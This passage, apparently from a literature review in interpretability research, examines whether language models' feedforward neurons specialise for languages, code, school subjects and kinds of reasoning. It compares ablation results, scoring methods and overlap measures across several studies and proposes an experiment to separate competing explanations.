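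| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Zeroing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than zeroing random neurons did. With 150 problems, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 5 points, so this effect is unlikely to be chance. The smaller differences are less certain, especially because each model had only one random set. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered Llama's accuracy by 10 points but made almost no difference in Mistral. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to how much Chinese mathematics each model was presumably trained on, but they have no figures for this.

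*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found a compact set of neurons that models need for arithmetic whether a problem is written in symbols, words or code. Some neurons attributed to code may therefore be arithmetic neurons that models also use for word problems.

The choice of comparison texts would favour this outcome. Code probably contained more digits, operators and explicit steps than the other categories, such as Wikipedia articles and translated sentences. A neuron that responds to any of these features would have a high share for code. Adding worked maths solutions as a fifth category would help, because a neuron equally active on code and maths could then have a share of at most 0.5 for code and would no longer count as strongly selective for it.

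### Readable subjects without dedicated neurons

A classifier could tell the four subject groups apart with more than 85 percent accuracy, even though no neuron was close to exclusive to any one group. This is possible because a classifier can combine many slight preferences. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 1.00 on biology and 1.15 on physics, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each subject. Its share for physics, counting only these two subjects, is 0.53, and a guess based on this neuron alone would be right 56 percent of the time. If 100 such neurons vary independently, a guess based on their sum would be right 93 percent of the time.

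The classifier's 85 percent accuracy may partly reflect differences between datasets rather than subjects, since the elementary science group consists of all the questions from two datasets and the other three groups come from a third. Elementary science also makes up more than 40 percent of the questions, so always guessing it would be right that often. Either way, reading a subject from a model's activations does not show that the model has neurons reserved for it.

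Subjects do have neurons of their own in some sense. Zeroing the 2 percent of neurons with the highest share for a subject group lowered accuracy on that group by an average of 12 to 18 points more than zeroing random neurons did. Accuracy on the other groups fell by 3 to 8 points. Armstrong and colleagues call the pattern flat and say that the ratio between the two drops never exceeds 2.4, but their own ranges contradict this. The model with the smallest average drop on other groups, 3.1 points, had a drop of at least 12.1 points on the matching groups, so its ratio is at least 3.9.

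Some of this specificity may not be real. The elementary science set harmed every group, and the appendix describes the other sets' effects as similar across groups, which is hard to reconcile with the averages. If Armstrong and colleagues selected and tested neurons on the same questions, overfitting could also have inflated the damage to the matching group. Overall, the subject results suggest weak specificity rather than neurons that respond almost exclusively to one subject.

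The school-subject results are hard to compare directly with the language results because the measures differ. Accuracy on four-option questions cannot fall much below 25 percent, whereas loss has no upper limit. Measuring loss on biology and history texts would put both sets of results on the same scale.

The overlap between sets does not help distinguish the two cases. Most pairs of subject sets overlapped as little as the language and code sets did, and the highest Jaccard index, between biomedicine and elementary science, was 0.016. Both divisions produce almost disjoint sets, even though only one produces strongly selective neurons. We would expect this if the share score itself limits overlap.

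### Subject overlap under other scores

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a different score in *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* and found much more sharing between subjects. They recorded Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's activations at the last token of exam questions in 14 subjects, and took the 500 neurons with the highest mean activation in each layer. Related subjects shared more of these neurons than unrelated ones, but even unrelated subjects shared a substantial number. The subjects' neurons differed most in the middle layers.

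A ranking by mean activation includes neurons that are active on all inputs, so some of this sharing results from the choice of score, just as the near-zero overlap in the other study does. Measuring at the last token of an exam question also makes overlap more likely, because the model is about to choose an answer in every subject.

Pan and colleagues then multiplied the activations of each subject's top 100 neurons by 1.5 and those of the next 400 by 1.2. Overall accuracy rose from 31.56 to 32.92 percent when they did this only in the 21 layers where it had helped on validation questions. The effect ranged from a gain of 5.29 points in chemistry to a loss of 4.95 in philosophy. Applying the boost in all 36 layers lowered accuracy to 29.41 percent. The small overall gain is poor evidence that the selected neurons help specifically with their subjects, because the study did not test the effect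 of boosting random neurons or another subject's neurons.

The same model gained 6.94 points from training a small network to set the strength of each neuron for each question, and six other models gained between 1.07 and 4.55 points. That network learned from correct answers, so the gains show that adjusting neurons can improve performance, but not that each subject has its own neurons.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the best comparison of overlaps between domains, in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They studied six models that divide their feedforward layers into experts, using text from chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. Their score for each neuron combines its activation, the length of its output vector and the weight the model gives to its expert. The score does not divide by activity on other domains, so a neuron can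 rank highly for several of them.

They also split each domain's documents in half and selected neurons from each half. The overlap between the two halves is a realistic upper reference for the overlap between domains. The ranges below cover the six models, and each percentage is the share of one set's neurons that also appear in the other.

| Neurons selected in each layer | Two samples of the same domain | Two different domains | Expected by chance |
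|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51–68% | 8–13% | 1% |
| 6.25% | 58–74% | 15–24% | 6.25% |

The neuron sets for different domains overlap far less than sets from two samples of the same domain, so they reflect something about the domain. They still overlap far more than chance would predict, so the domains don't have separate populations of neurons. At the larger size, on average only 28 to 40 percent of a set's neurons belonged to no other set.

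The averages mix subjects with a language and with code, so they do not show how far mathematics differs from medicine. They also do not show the effect of question format. Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice and open-ended material on the same content. The neuron sets for the two formats shared 35 percent of their neurons on average, while sets from two samples in the same format shared 61 to 67 percent. A set of "medical neurons" selected only on exam questions would therefore partly reflect the exam format.

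### Why language neurons pass here and fail in CRANE

In *CRANE*, Le and Li found that zeroing language neurons selected by activation hardly changed a model's accuracy, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found severe damage. The two studies used different scores, outcome measures and models, and other experiments indicate that at least the score and the outcome measure affect the result.

The CRANE experiment tested LAPE, the entropy score based on how often a neuron's gate value exceeds zero. LAPE usually selects 1 percent of all neurons for all languages together, whereas Armstrong and colleagues used the average size of the full activation and selected 2 percent for each language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compared scores within one model, Llama-3.1-8B, by intervening on the neurons each score selected and measuring the loss.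 Its results show that whether a model appears to have English neurons can depend on the score. Intervening on LAPE's English neurons did no measurable damage to English, while intervening on those selected by the paper's own score, which compares full distributions of gate values, raised the loss by 1.47 nats on Wikipedia text and 1.87 on another corpus.

Namazifard and Galke also used LAPE, and one of their models was Llama-2-7B, the model in the CRANE experiment. Zeroing a language's neurons raised perplexity mainly on text in that language, while zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect. In the same model, then, LAPE passed a test of perplexity but failed a test of multiple-choice accuracy, although the languages and texts differed.

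Perplexity and loss depend on every token the model has to predict, while a multiple-choice score depends only on which letter the model chooses. So a model that can no longer write Chinese might still choose the right letter after reading a Chinese question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy in Chinese and Vietnamese was also not far above guessing to begin with, which left little room for a drop.

The outcome measure is probably not the whole explanation. In the chat version of the model, Le and Li also zeroed the neurons LAPE had identified as Chinese, and the quality score for open-ended answers in Chinese fell only from 6.83 to 6.73. This suggests that LAPE misses many of the neurons a model needs to write Chinese, unless the grader also accepted answers in another language.

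The models may account for some of the remaining difference, since Llama-2-7B was trained mostly on English text and the three models that Armstrong and colleagues used are newer. Nobody has yet used both scores to select neurons in one of these models and measured both loss and accuracy. That experiment would separate the three explanations.

Even where a language has neurons of its own, the neurons it shares with other languages may matter more for answering questions. Wang, Haddow and colleagues gave models the same inputs in ten languages and found that disabling the neurons active in all ten lowered performance by up to 91.6 percent. A language's own neurons may mostly control which words the model can produce, while much of what the model needs to find the answer lies outside them.

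### Culture neurons

Namazifard and Galke tested whether models also have neurons for cultures, separate from those for the associated languages. They gathered 85.2 million tokens of proverbs, survey statements, stories and other material for six cultures, and selected neurons with the same entropy score they used for languages. Of the culture neurons, 57 percent were not also selected for the associated language. Zeroing only these "pure" culture neurons raised perplexity about 76 percent as much as zeroing all the culture neurons. Perplexity rose mainly on text from the matching culture.

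The pure neurons may not represent culture, however, because the cultural text is in the culture's own language. For example, a survey statement for German culture reads "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" ("Family is important in my life"). The researchers selected the language neurons using Wikipedia, so a neuron that responds to everyday German but not to encyclopaedic German would count as a pure culture neuron. Testing the neurons on English texts about German customs, and on everyday German texts with no particular cultural content, would show whether they respond to the culture or the language.

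Namazifard and Galke also report that no neuron belonged to the pure sets of all six cultures, and infer that cultural representations are highly specific. Their selection method almost guarantees this lack of overlap, because they kept only the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, and a neuron that is about equally active for all six cultures has nearly the highest entropy possible.

### Does the training data explain the difference?

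Armstrong and colleagues propose that a category develops its own neurons only if its training text uses different tokens from the text of other categories. Chinese and English share few tokens, so training on one would leave the neurons used for the other mostly unchanged. Biology and physics questions share most of their words and grammar, so training on either would adjust the same neurons.

Evidence on scripts and programming languages fits this idea. Verma and colleagues found that writing the same Hindi sentences in Latin letters, which changes the tokens but not the language, produced a largely different set of language neurons. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025), neurons selected for one programming language often mattered for similar ones. Ablating Llama-3.1-8B's C++ neurons lowered its performance on Java by 35.8 percent, and ablating its Python neurons lowered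 its performance on JavaScript by 77.6 percent. But ablating Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's Python neurons had a negligible effect on JavaScript, so the similarity of two languages does not determine whether their neurons are separable.

Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters, are another intermediate case. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, 93 percent of the neurons associated with Chinese were also associated with at least one other language, most often Japanese. Intervening on the neurons specific to Chinese raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia text by only 0.01 nats, whereas intervening on those shared by Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 nats for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese.

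Armstrong and colleagues did not include Japanese in their comparison. If they had, a neuron equally active on Chinese and Japanese could not have passed the threshold for Chinese. Some of their Chinese neurons may therefore have looked exclusive to Chinese only because the closest language was missing.

The difference between languages and subjects may also come from averaging over tokens rather than from training. Almost every token of a Chinese text is Chinese, but only a few words of a biology question are specific to biology. Suppose a neuron has a magnitude of 5 on one biology token in a thousand, such as "mitochondria", and 0.05 on all other tokens. Its average is 0.055 on biology and 0.05 on each of the other three subjects. Its share for biology is therefore 0.27, close to the 0.25 of a neutral neuron, so it would go unnoticed even though it responds strongly only to biology. Scoring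 neurons by their highest activations, or only on the words that distinguish the subjects, would show how many such neurons the average hides.

Differences in vocabulary also do not fully explain domain preferences. When Zhou and colleagues restricted the comparison to token types that occur in all their domains, neuron sets from the same domain still overlapped more than sets from different domains. The surrounding text must therefore affect which neurons are most active.

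Training methods may matter too. Pochinkov and Schoots found code and general text less separable in Pythia than in three model families trained with dropout, but those families differed from Pythia in other ways, including training data.

None of these studies varied the training data while keeping everything else fixed. One such experiment would train two small models on the same English and Spanish sentences, grouped into single-language documents for one model and mixed-language documents for the other. If separating the languages in the training text produces separate neurons, the model trained on mixed documents should have fewer language neurons. The superposition account suggests it should have more, because features that often occur together interfere more if they share neurons.

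## Whether language and different kinds of reasoning use separate neurons

Unlike languages and school subjects, which are kinds of text, grammar, arithmetic and working out what someone feels are kinds of processing. In people, they depend largely on different parts of the brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues summarise evidence that the brain's language regions respond little to arithmetic, and that people with damage confined to those regions lose much of their language but can still largely calculate and reason. Several researchers have used neuroscientists' methods to look for a similar division in language models. They have found better evidence for this division than there is for one between school subjects, but it mainly concerns the neurons that push a model towards one answer or another.

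### Sentences and lists of non-words

AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for language units in 18 models of up to 13 billion parameters. They used the 240 sentences and 240 lists of non-words that neuroscientists use to locate language regions. They cut every text to 12 tokens to equalise length, so a model received only the first few non-words of each list. They then selected the 1 percent of units whose response to sentences most reliably exceeded their response to non-words, measured by Welch's t-statistic at the last token. In ten of the models, they zeroed these units and, for comparison, three random sets of the same size. The table shows average scores over the ten models.

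| Test | Intact | Language units zeroed | Random units zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxGym (syntax) | 80.8 | 34.4 | 78.0 |
| BLiMP (choosing the grammatical sentence of two) | 82.7 | 58.7 | 80.8 |
| GLUE (general language understanding) | 56.5 | 41.3 | 54.0 |

Zeroing the selected units removed almost three quarters of the accuracy on BLiMP above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Zeroing only 0.125 percent of the units lowered the average over the three tests from 73.3 to 61.0. On new texts, the selected units responded most to ordinary sentences and less to scrambled sentences, sentences with non-words in place of the content words, and equations or C++ code.

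None of this shows that the language units are separate from those used for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that a model without its language units cannot do any task given in words. They do not report maths scores after this ablation, but the damaged models' writing makes the claim plausible. For example, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool". Comparing activations on sentences and non-words probably identifies whatever units a model needs to read, and the model also needs those units for any reasoning task given in words.

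They then tried two other contrasts from neuroscience in ten instruction-tuned models. To find units for demanding reasoning, they compared sums using numbers between 100 and 200 to sums using numbers up to 20. To find units for social reasoning, they compared ten stories about a person's false belief to ten about an outdated photograph or record.

| Test | Intact | Selected units zeroed | Random units zeroed |
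|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (multiple choice) | 37.5 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| ToMi (where a character thinks an object is) | 64.9 | 60.0 | 60.1 |

On average, zeroing the social units did no more damage than zeroing random ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues count three models with specialised reasoning units and four with specialised social units, but results for individual models are erratic. In Phi-3.5-Mini, zeroing the reasoning units lowered the MATH score by 8 points, while zeroing random units did not lower it. In Qwen2.5-3B, zeroing the social units lowered the ToMi score by 4 points, while zeroing random units lowered it by 17.

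These results are weak evidence against specialised units, because the contrasts were crude. The harder sums also had longer numbers, so a unit that responded only to the number of digits could separate them from the easy ones. Twenty stories are very few for choosing among tens of thousands of units. Three of the models also scored below 30 percent on MATH, where guessing would give 25 percent, so their scores had little room to fall.

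The units in this study are entries of each layer's output, the residual stream. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 of these units and 458,752 feedforward neurons. Zeroing an entry removes what every earlier attention and feedforward sublayer contributed to it, so the damage cannot be traced to feedforward neurons. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) also object, in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, that the ablation may have removed a few outliers that the whole model depends on, with values up to 20 times as large as others in their layer, rather than a language network. A large value does not by itself raise a unit's t-statistic, but an outlier that differs reliably between sentences and non-words would still rank highly. Random units of similar magnitude would have been a better control.

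### Grammar is not one capability either

Kryvosheieva and colleagues applied a similar method to 67 grammatical phenomena, again mostly on entries of the residual stream. Zeroing the top 1 percent of units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on new sentences testing it by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average drop ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Gemma. Zeroing 5 percent of the units lowered accuracy by 15.2 points for the selected sets and 12.7 for random sets, which narrowed the gap from 5.9 points to 2.5.

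No unit in any model belonged to the sets for all 67 phenomena, which counts against a general grammar module. The main overlap is among different kinds of agreement, whose sets share two to three times as many units with each other as with sets for other phenomena. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched the outputs of the attention and feedforward sublayers separately, agreement drew mainly on feedforward outputs, while relations between distant words, such as a question word and the gap it fills, drew mainly on attention. In Gemma, agreement sets for English and Russian shared 10 percent of their units and those for English and Chinese shared 2.2 percent, compared with 1 percent expected by chance. The researchers did not test whether removing the shared units damages every kind of agreement.

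### Four domains in larger models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by Han, Andreas and colleagues, is the broadest test and the most directly relevant to feedforward neurons. It covers 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks are linguistic, 20 involve formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine concern the physical world and nine concern people. The paper groups the tasks by the brain networks thought to support them, although many of the tasks have never been given to people in a brain scanner.

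Each task consists of minimal pairs in which a small change to the prompt changes the answer. For example, "86 + 15" becomes "86 + 16", or Ali loses a competition instead of winning it, so the answer changes from joyful to sad. Han and colleagues kept only pairs where the model answered both versions correctly, and left out a task if the model did so for fewer than 60 percent of its pairs. They scored every feedforward neuron by attribution patching at the last token before the answer, and selected the 0.1 percent with the highest positive scores, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

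The neurons selected for tasks from different domains were mostly different, but they overlapped more than chance would predict. The average overlap (Jaccard index) was 12.9 percent for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0 percent for two from different domains. For sets of 2,000 neurons, that means about 460 shared neurons within a domain and 120 across domains. Two sets drawn at random from the whole model would share about two neurons, an index of 0.05 percent, so the overlap between domains is about 60 times the chance level. This baseline is too low because the selected neurons lie mostly in the same middle and late layers. But if they all lay in a quarter of the layers, the overlap between domains would still be about 15 times the chance level.

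To test what the neurons do, Han and colleagues selected them using one task and then changed their activations while the model did another. They replaced each selected neuron's activation with its value on the altered version of the second task's prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they did not. Using different tasks for selection and testing is a strength, because changing neurons that only fitted the wording of one task would not reduce accuracy much on another.

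| Domain | Overlap within | Overlap with other domains | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on other domains' tasks | Drop on this domain from others' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

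Language is the most separate domain and social reasoning the least. For social reasoning, the differences in damage are not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.07 and 0.15). The headline averages show a stronger effect than the typical domain does because they are taken over pairs of tasks, and about two thirds of the within-domain pairs are pairs of formal tasks. Many of these pairs contain closely related tasks, such as the same additions written in digits and in words. If each domain counts equally, the average drop within a domain is 19.1 points and the average overlap is 11.4 percent.

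All six models show the pattern, but it weakens as the sets of neurons get larger. With the top 5 percent of neurons, the overlap is 14.1 percent within domains and 10.2 percent across them. In Qwen2.5-32B, swapping sets of that size lowered the score by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points across domains. Each domain seems to have a small core of neurons that matter mainly to it, along with many that also matter to the others.

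### Misleading a model and depriving it

The large drops come from swapped-input ablation, which removes information and also adds misleading information. Han and colleagues also tried mean and zero ablation in Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows the drop on other tasks in the same domain, in percentage points.

| Domain | Value from the altered prompt | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
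| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Replacing the activations of a domain's neurons with averages or zeros lowered accuracy in the other domains by no more than 0.7 points. The damage is therefore still specific, but it is small. A model without its physical-reasoning neurons answers almost as many physical questions correctly as before. These neurons can evidently steer an answer within their domain, but the model can mostly do without a set of this size. The study used the sets from other domains as controls and had no random sets for comparison.

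A single example suggests the effect of zeroing larger sets, the top 5 percent of neurons. Asked about a rubber band left in a hot car, Qwen2.5-32B gave correct physics in faulty English when its language neurons were zeroed. When its physical-reasoning neurons were zeroed instead, it wrote grammatically but drew wrong conclusions.

This seems to contradict AlKhamissi and colleagues, who expect a model without language units to fail at everything. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Minimal pairs miss neurons that are equally active on both versions, including those that help the model read. The language neurons Han and colleagues found determine whether the model writes "stand" or "stands", and a model can do arithmetic without them. The reasoning domains may also share a lot of processing that minimal pairs miss because both versions of every problem require it.

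### Meaning, ability and the form of the answer

Tasks from one domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons might be responding to the vocabulary. Han and colleagues compared how tasks cluster by shared neurons with how they cluster by prompt similarity. They scored each clustering with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the clusters match the four domains exactly and about 0 if they match no better than chance.

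| Basis for clustering the tasks | Match with the four domains |
|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.39 |
| Word embeddings (GloVe) | 0.36 |
| Shared words (TF-IDF) | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's input embeddings | 0.04 |

Similarity of meaning accounts for part of the division, but not all of it. In a regression, belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after controlling for each of these measures. The coefficient was 0.14 with sentence embeddings and between 0.38 and 0.47 with the cruder measures, so much of the domain effect may be associated with what the prompts are about.

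Han and colleagues used GPT-2 small as a further control because it has some grasp of word meanings but cannot do most of the tasks. It answered both versions correctly for 77 percent of the language pairs but only 3 to 9 percent of the reasoning pairs. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely significant. Han and colleagues conclude that the division depends on being able to solve the tasks. They call the effect in GPT-2 an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model, but their own measure of effect size is 0.37 for GPT-2, about half the smallest large-model value of 0.68. The comparison is also rough because 0.1 percent of GPT-2's feedforward neurons is only about 37.

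Neither control accounts for the form of the answer. Arithmetic tasks all end in a number, most of the language tasks end in one of two forms of a word, and many physical and social tasks end in one of two labels. The researchers scored neurons just before the answer, so a neuron that helps the model choose between numbers would appear in every arithmetic set, even if it plays no part in the calculation. The similarity measures cannot rule this out because they cover only the prompts. The GPT-2 results cannot rule it out either, because GPT-2 usually ranks the same answer higher for both versions of a reasoning problem, so neurons that switch its answer would be hard to find.

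Tasks already in the battery could distinguish between the two explanations. Some of the code tasks return a number and others return a word, such as "apple" or "banana". If the neuron sets reflect reasoning about code, the sets for these two groups should overlap strongly. If they reflect the answer, the sets for the tasks that return numbers should overlap more with those for arithmetic.

### Formal and functional language tasks

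Hanna and colleagues also used attribution, but found much less separation when measured by overlap. They compared five tasks that test the form of language, such as subject-verb agreement and the plural of invented words, with five that test what a speaker does with it, such as keeping track of objects or recalling a capital city. In five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, they looked for each task's circuit, the smallest set of connections between attention heads and feedforward layers that preserves at least 85 percent of the model's performance. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index of their connections and by cross-task faithfulness, the share of performance on one task that remains when only another task's circuit works normally. The table gives medians.

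| Pair of tasks | Overlap of connections | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The circuits for formal tasks are hardly distinct from the others when compared by overlap, but they form their own cluster when compared by cross-task faithfulness. The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally, while performance depends mostly on the few connections with large effects. Hanna and colleagues therefore give more weight to cross-task faithfulness. But faithfulness between formal tasks is still low, at 0.11, which means that a formal task's circuit typically recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another formal task.

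The circuits for every task included every feedforward layer, so any division between tasks within those layers must be in which neurons they use. When Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with single "neurons", cross-task faithfulness distinguished formal from functional tasks more clearly, though overlap remained low between all the circuits. These "neurons" were again entries of the vectors that components output, so the experiment does not show how the hidden neurons of a feedforward layer are divided between tasks.

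Han and colleagues may have found a more unified language domain partly because of the tasks they chose. Five of their eight language tasks test agreement, the one part of grammar for which Kryvosheieva and colleagues found substantial sharing. Only two of the five formal tasks in the other study test it. Reporting the overlap between agreement and the remaining language tasks, such as naming the category that gems or trees belong to, would show whether the neurons are shared across language tasks in general or mainly across agreement tasks.

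### Why school subjects look different

Armstrong and colleagues found no neuron with even 60 percent of its activation on one group of school subjects. This need not contradict Han and colleagues' results, because they did not test whether their neurons are exclusive to a domain. A neuron can be among the most influential on arithmetic and still be highly active on everything else. The two studies can be compared only on overlap and damage, where their results are more similar than their conclusions suggest.

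| | School subjects (Armstrong and colleagues) | Four domains (Han and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of models | 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | 24 to 123 billion parameters |
| Prompts | Exam questions on each subject | Minimal pairs with different answers |
| Score | Share of activation magnitude | Estimated effect on the answer |
| Tokens | All tokens of the question | Last token before the answer |
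| Neurons selected | 2% | 0.1% |
| Replacement value | Zero | Value from the altered prompt |
| Overlap between categories | At most 1.6% | 3.0% on average |
| Damage to own category | 12 to 18 points more than random | 25.9 points |
| Damage to other categories | 3 to 8 points | 2.5 points |

Only the damage is informative about whether the neurons are separate, because the share score itself limits overlap. The damage is more specific in the second study, but the studies differ in too many ways to attribute this to any one difference in design.

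The score is probably part of the explanation. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, studied 17 models of up to 72 billion parameters and ranked language-selective feedforward neurons in two ways, by gradient times activation and by the difference in activation magnitude. An asymmetry between the languages reversed when they switched scores. The choice of score also affected their results for numbers. Ranking neurons by how steadily their activation rises or falls with a number's size found only neurons that behave this way, while a criterion that allowed for curves also found neurons that peak at a middle value. Changing the score can therefore change the conclusion, but neither result shows that it would make subjects look separable.

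Among the six models that Han and colleagues tested, separation does not grow with model size. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them is 3.5 at 24 billion parameters, highest at 32 billion and 4.3 at 123 billion. So size makes no obvious difference once a model can do the tasks. It could still matter in smaller models, including all those in the subject study and those tested by AlKhamissi, Hanna and their colleagues.

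The choice of prompts may affect which neurons are identified as much as the choice of score does. Comparing biology questions with history questions identifies neurons that respond to the topic, whereas minimal pairs, which differ only in a detail that changes the answer, identify neurons that respond to that detail. Pan and colleagues found that a layer's average activation magnitude hardly differs between school subjects, except in some of the deeper layers, and that subjects differ more in which neurons are active. Layer averages could therefore easily miss any subject-specific processing, which minimal pairs on biology and history might reveal.

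Another possible explanation is that subjects lack neurons of their own because they are not distinct capabilities. Answering a question on anatomy and one on the French Revolution may both mean recalling a fact and matching it to an option, whereas adding numbers and judging someone's mood have little in common. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it, because nobody has scored subjects and kinds of reasoning in the same way.

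Explanations for the separation also differ. Armstrong and colleagues point to differences in tokens. Han and colleagues suggest that a model often needs several kinds of reasoning at once, as when it predicts the end of a detective story, and that these would interfere with each other if they shared neurons. This idea fits the superposition account better, but they did not test it.

Neurons may not be the best unit for testing whether language and different kinds of reasoning are separate. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma-2-2B into 270 clusters and linked them to capabilities. Suppressing linked clusters lowered the probability of the correct answer more than suppressing unrelated ones did. However, the test is partly circular because they had used the effects of interventions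 to choose the links. They also did not run the test on feedforward neurons for comparison.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Giving the same models both sets of tasks could help distinguish the remaining explanations. The Qwen2.5 family is convenient because Armstrong and colleagues used its 1.5-billion-parameter model and Han and colleagues used its 32- and 72-billion-parameter models. The school-subject questions would need minimal pairs, such as a biology question where changing one word changes which option is correct. The researcher would then score every neuron on both sets of tasks by activation and by attribution, using the same pairs, tokens and number of selected neurons. The activation score could be the difference in magnitude between the two versions of a question. Repeating the test with the original, unpaired exam questions would show how much the prompts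 contribute to the results.

The ablations should all use the same replacement value, include random sets of neurons matched by layer as controls, and be tested on questions that weren't used to select the neurons. The answers should have the same form in every category, such as a choice between two words in varying order. Otherwise the selected neurons might again reflect the difference between numbers and words rather than the difference between arithmetic and social reasoning.

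| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Attribution separates both subjects and kinds of reasoning, and activation separates neither | The score |
| Both scores separate kinds of reasoning, and neither separates subjects | What counts as a capability |
| Both scores separate subjects on minimal pairs but not on ordinary exam questions | The prompts |
| The 32-billion-parameter model shows separation that the 1.5-billion one lacks, with either score | Size or ability |

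To test whether model size or ability explains the separation, the researcher could compare the models only on tasks that both solve. If the smaller model shows the same separation on those tasks, ability is the better explanation. A mixed result is quite likely. For example, attribution might clearly show a division that activation shows only faintly. In that case, how large each effect is would matter more than whether it passes a threshold.
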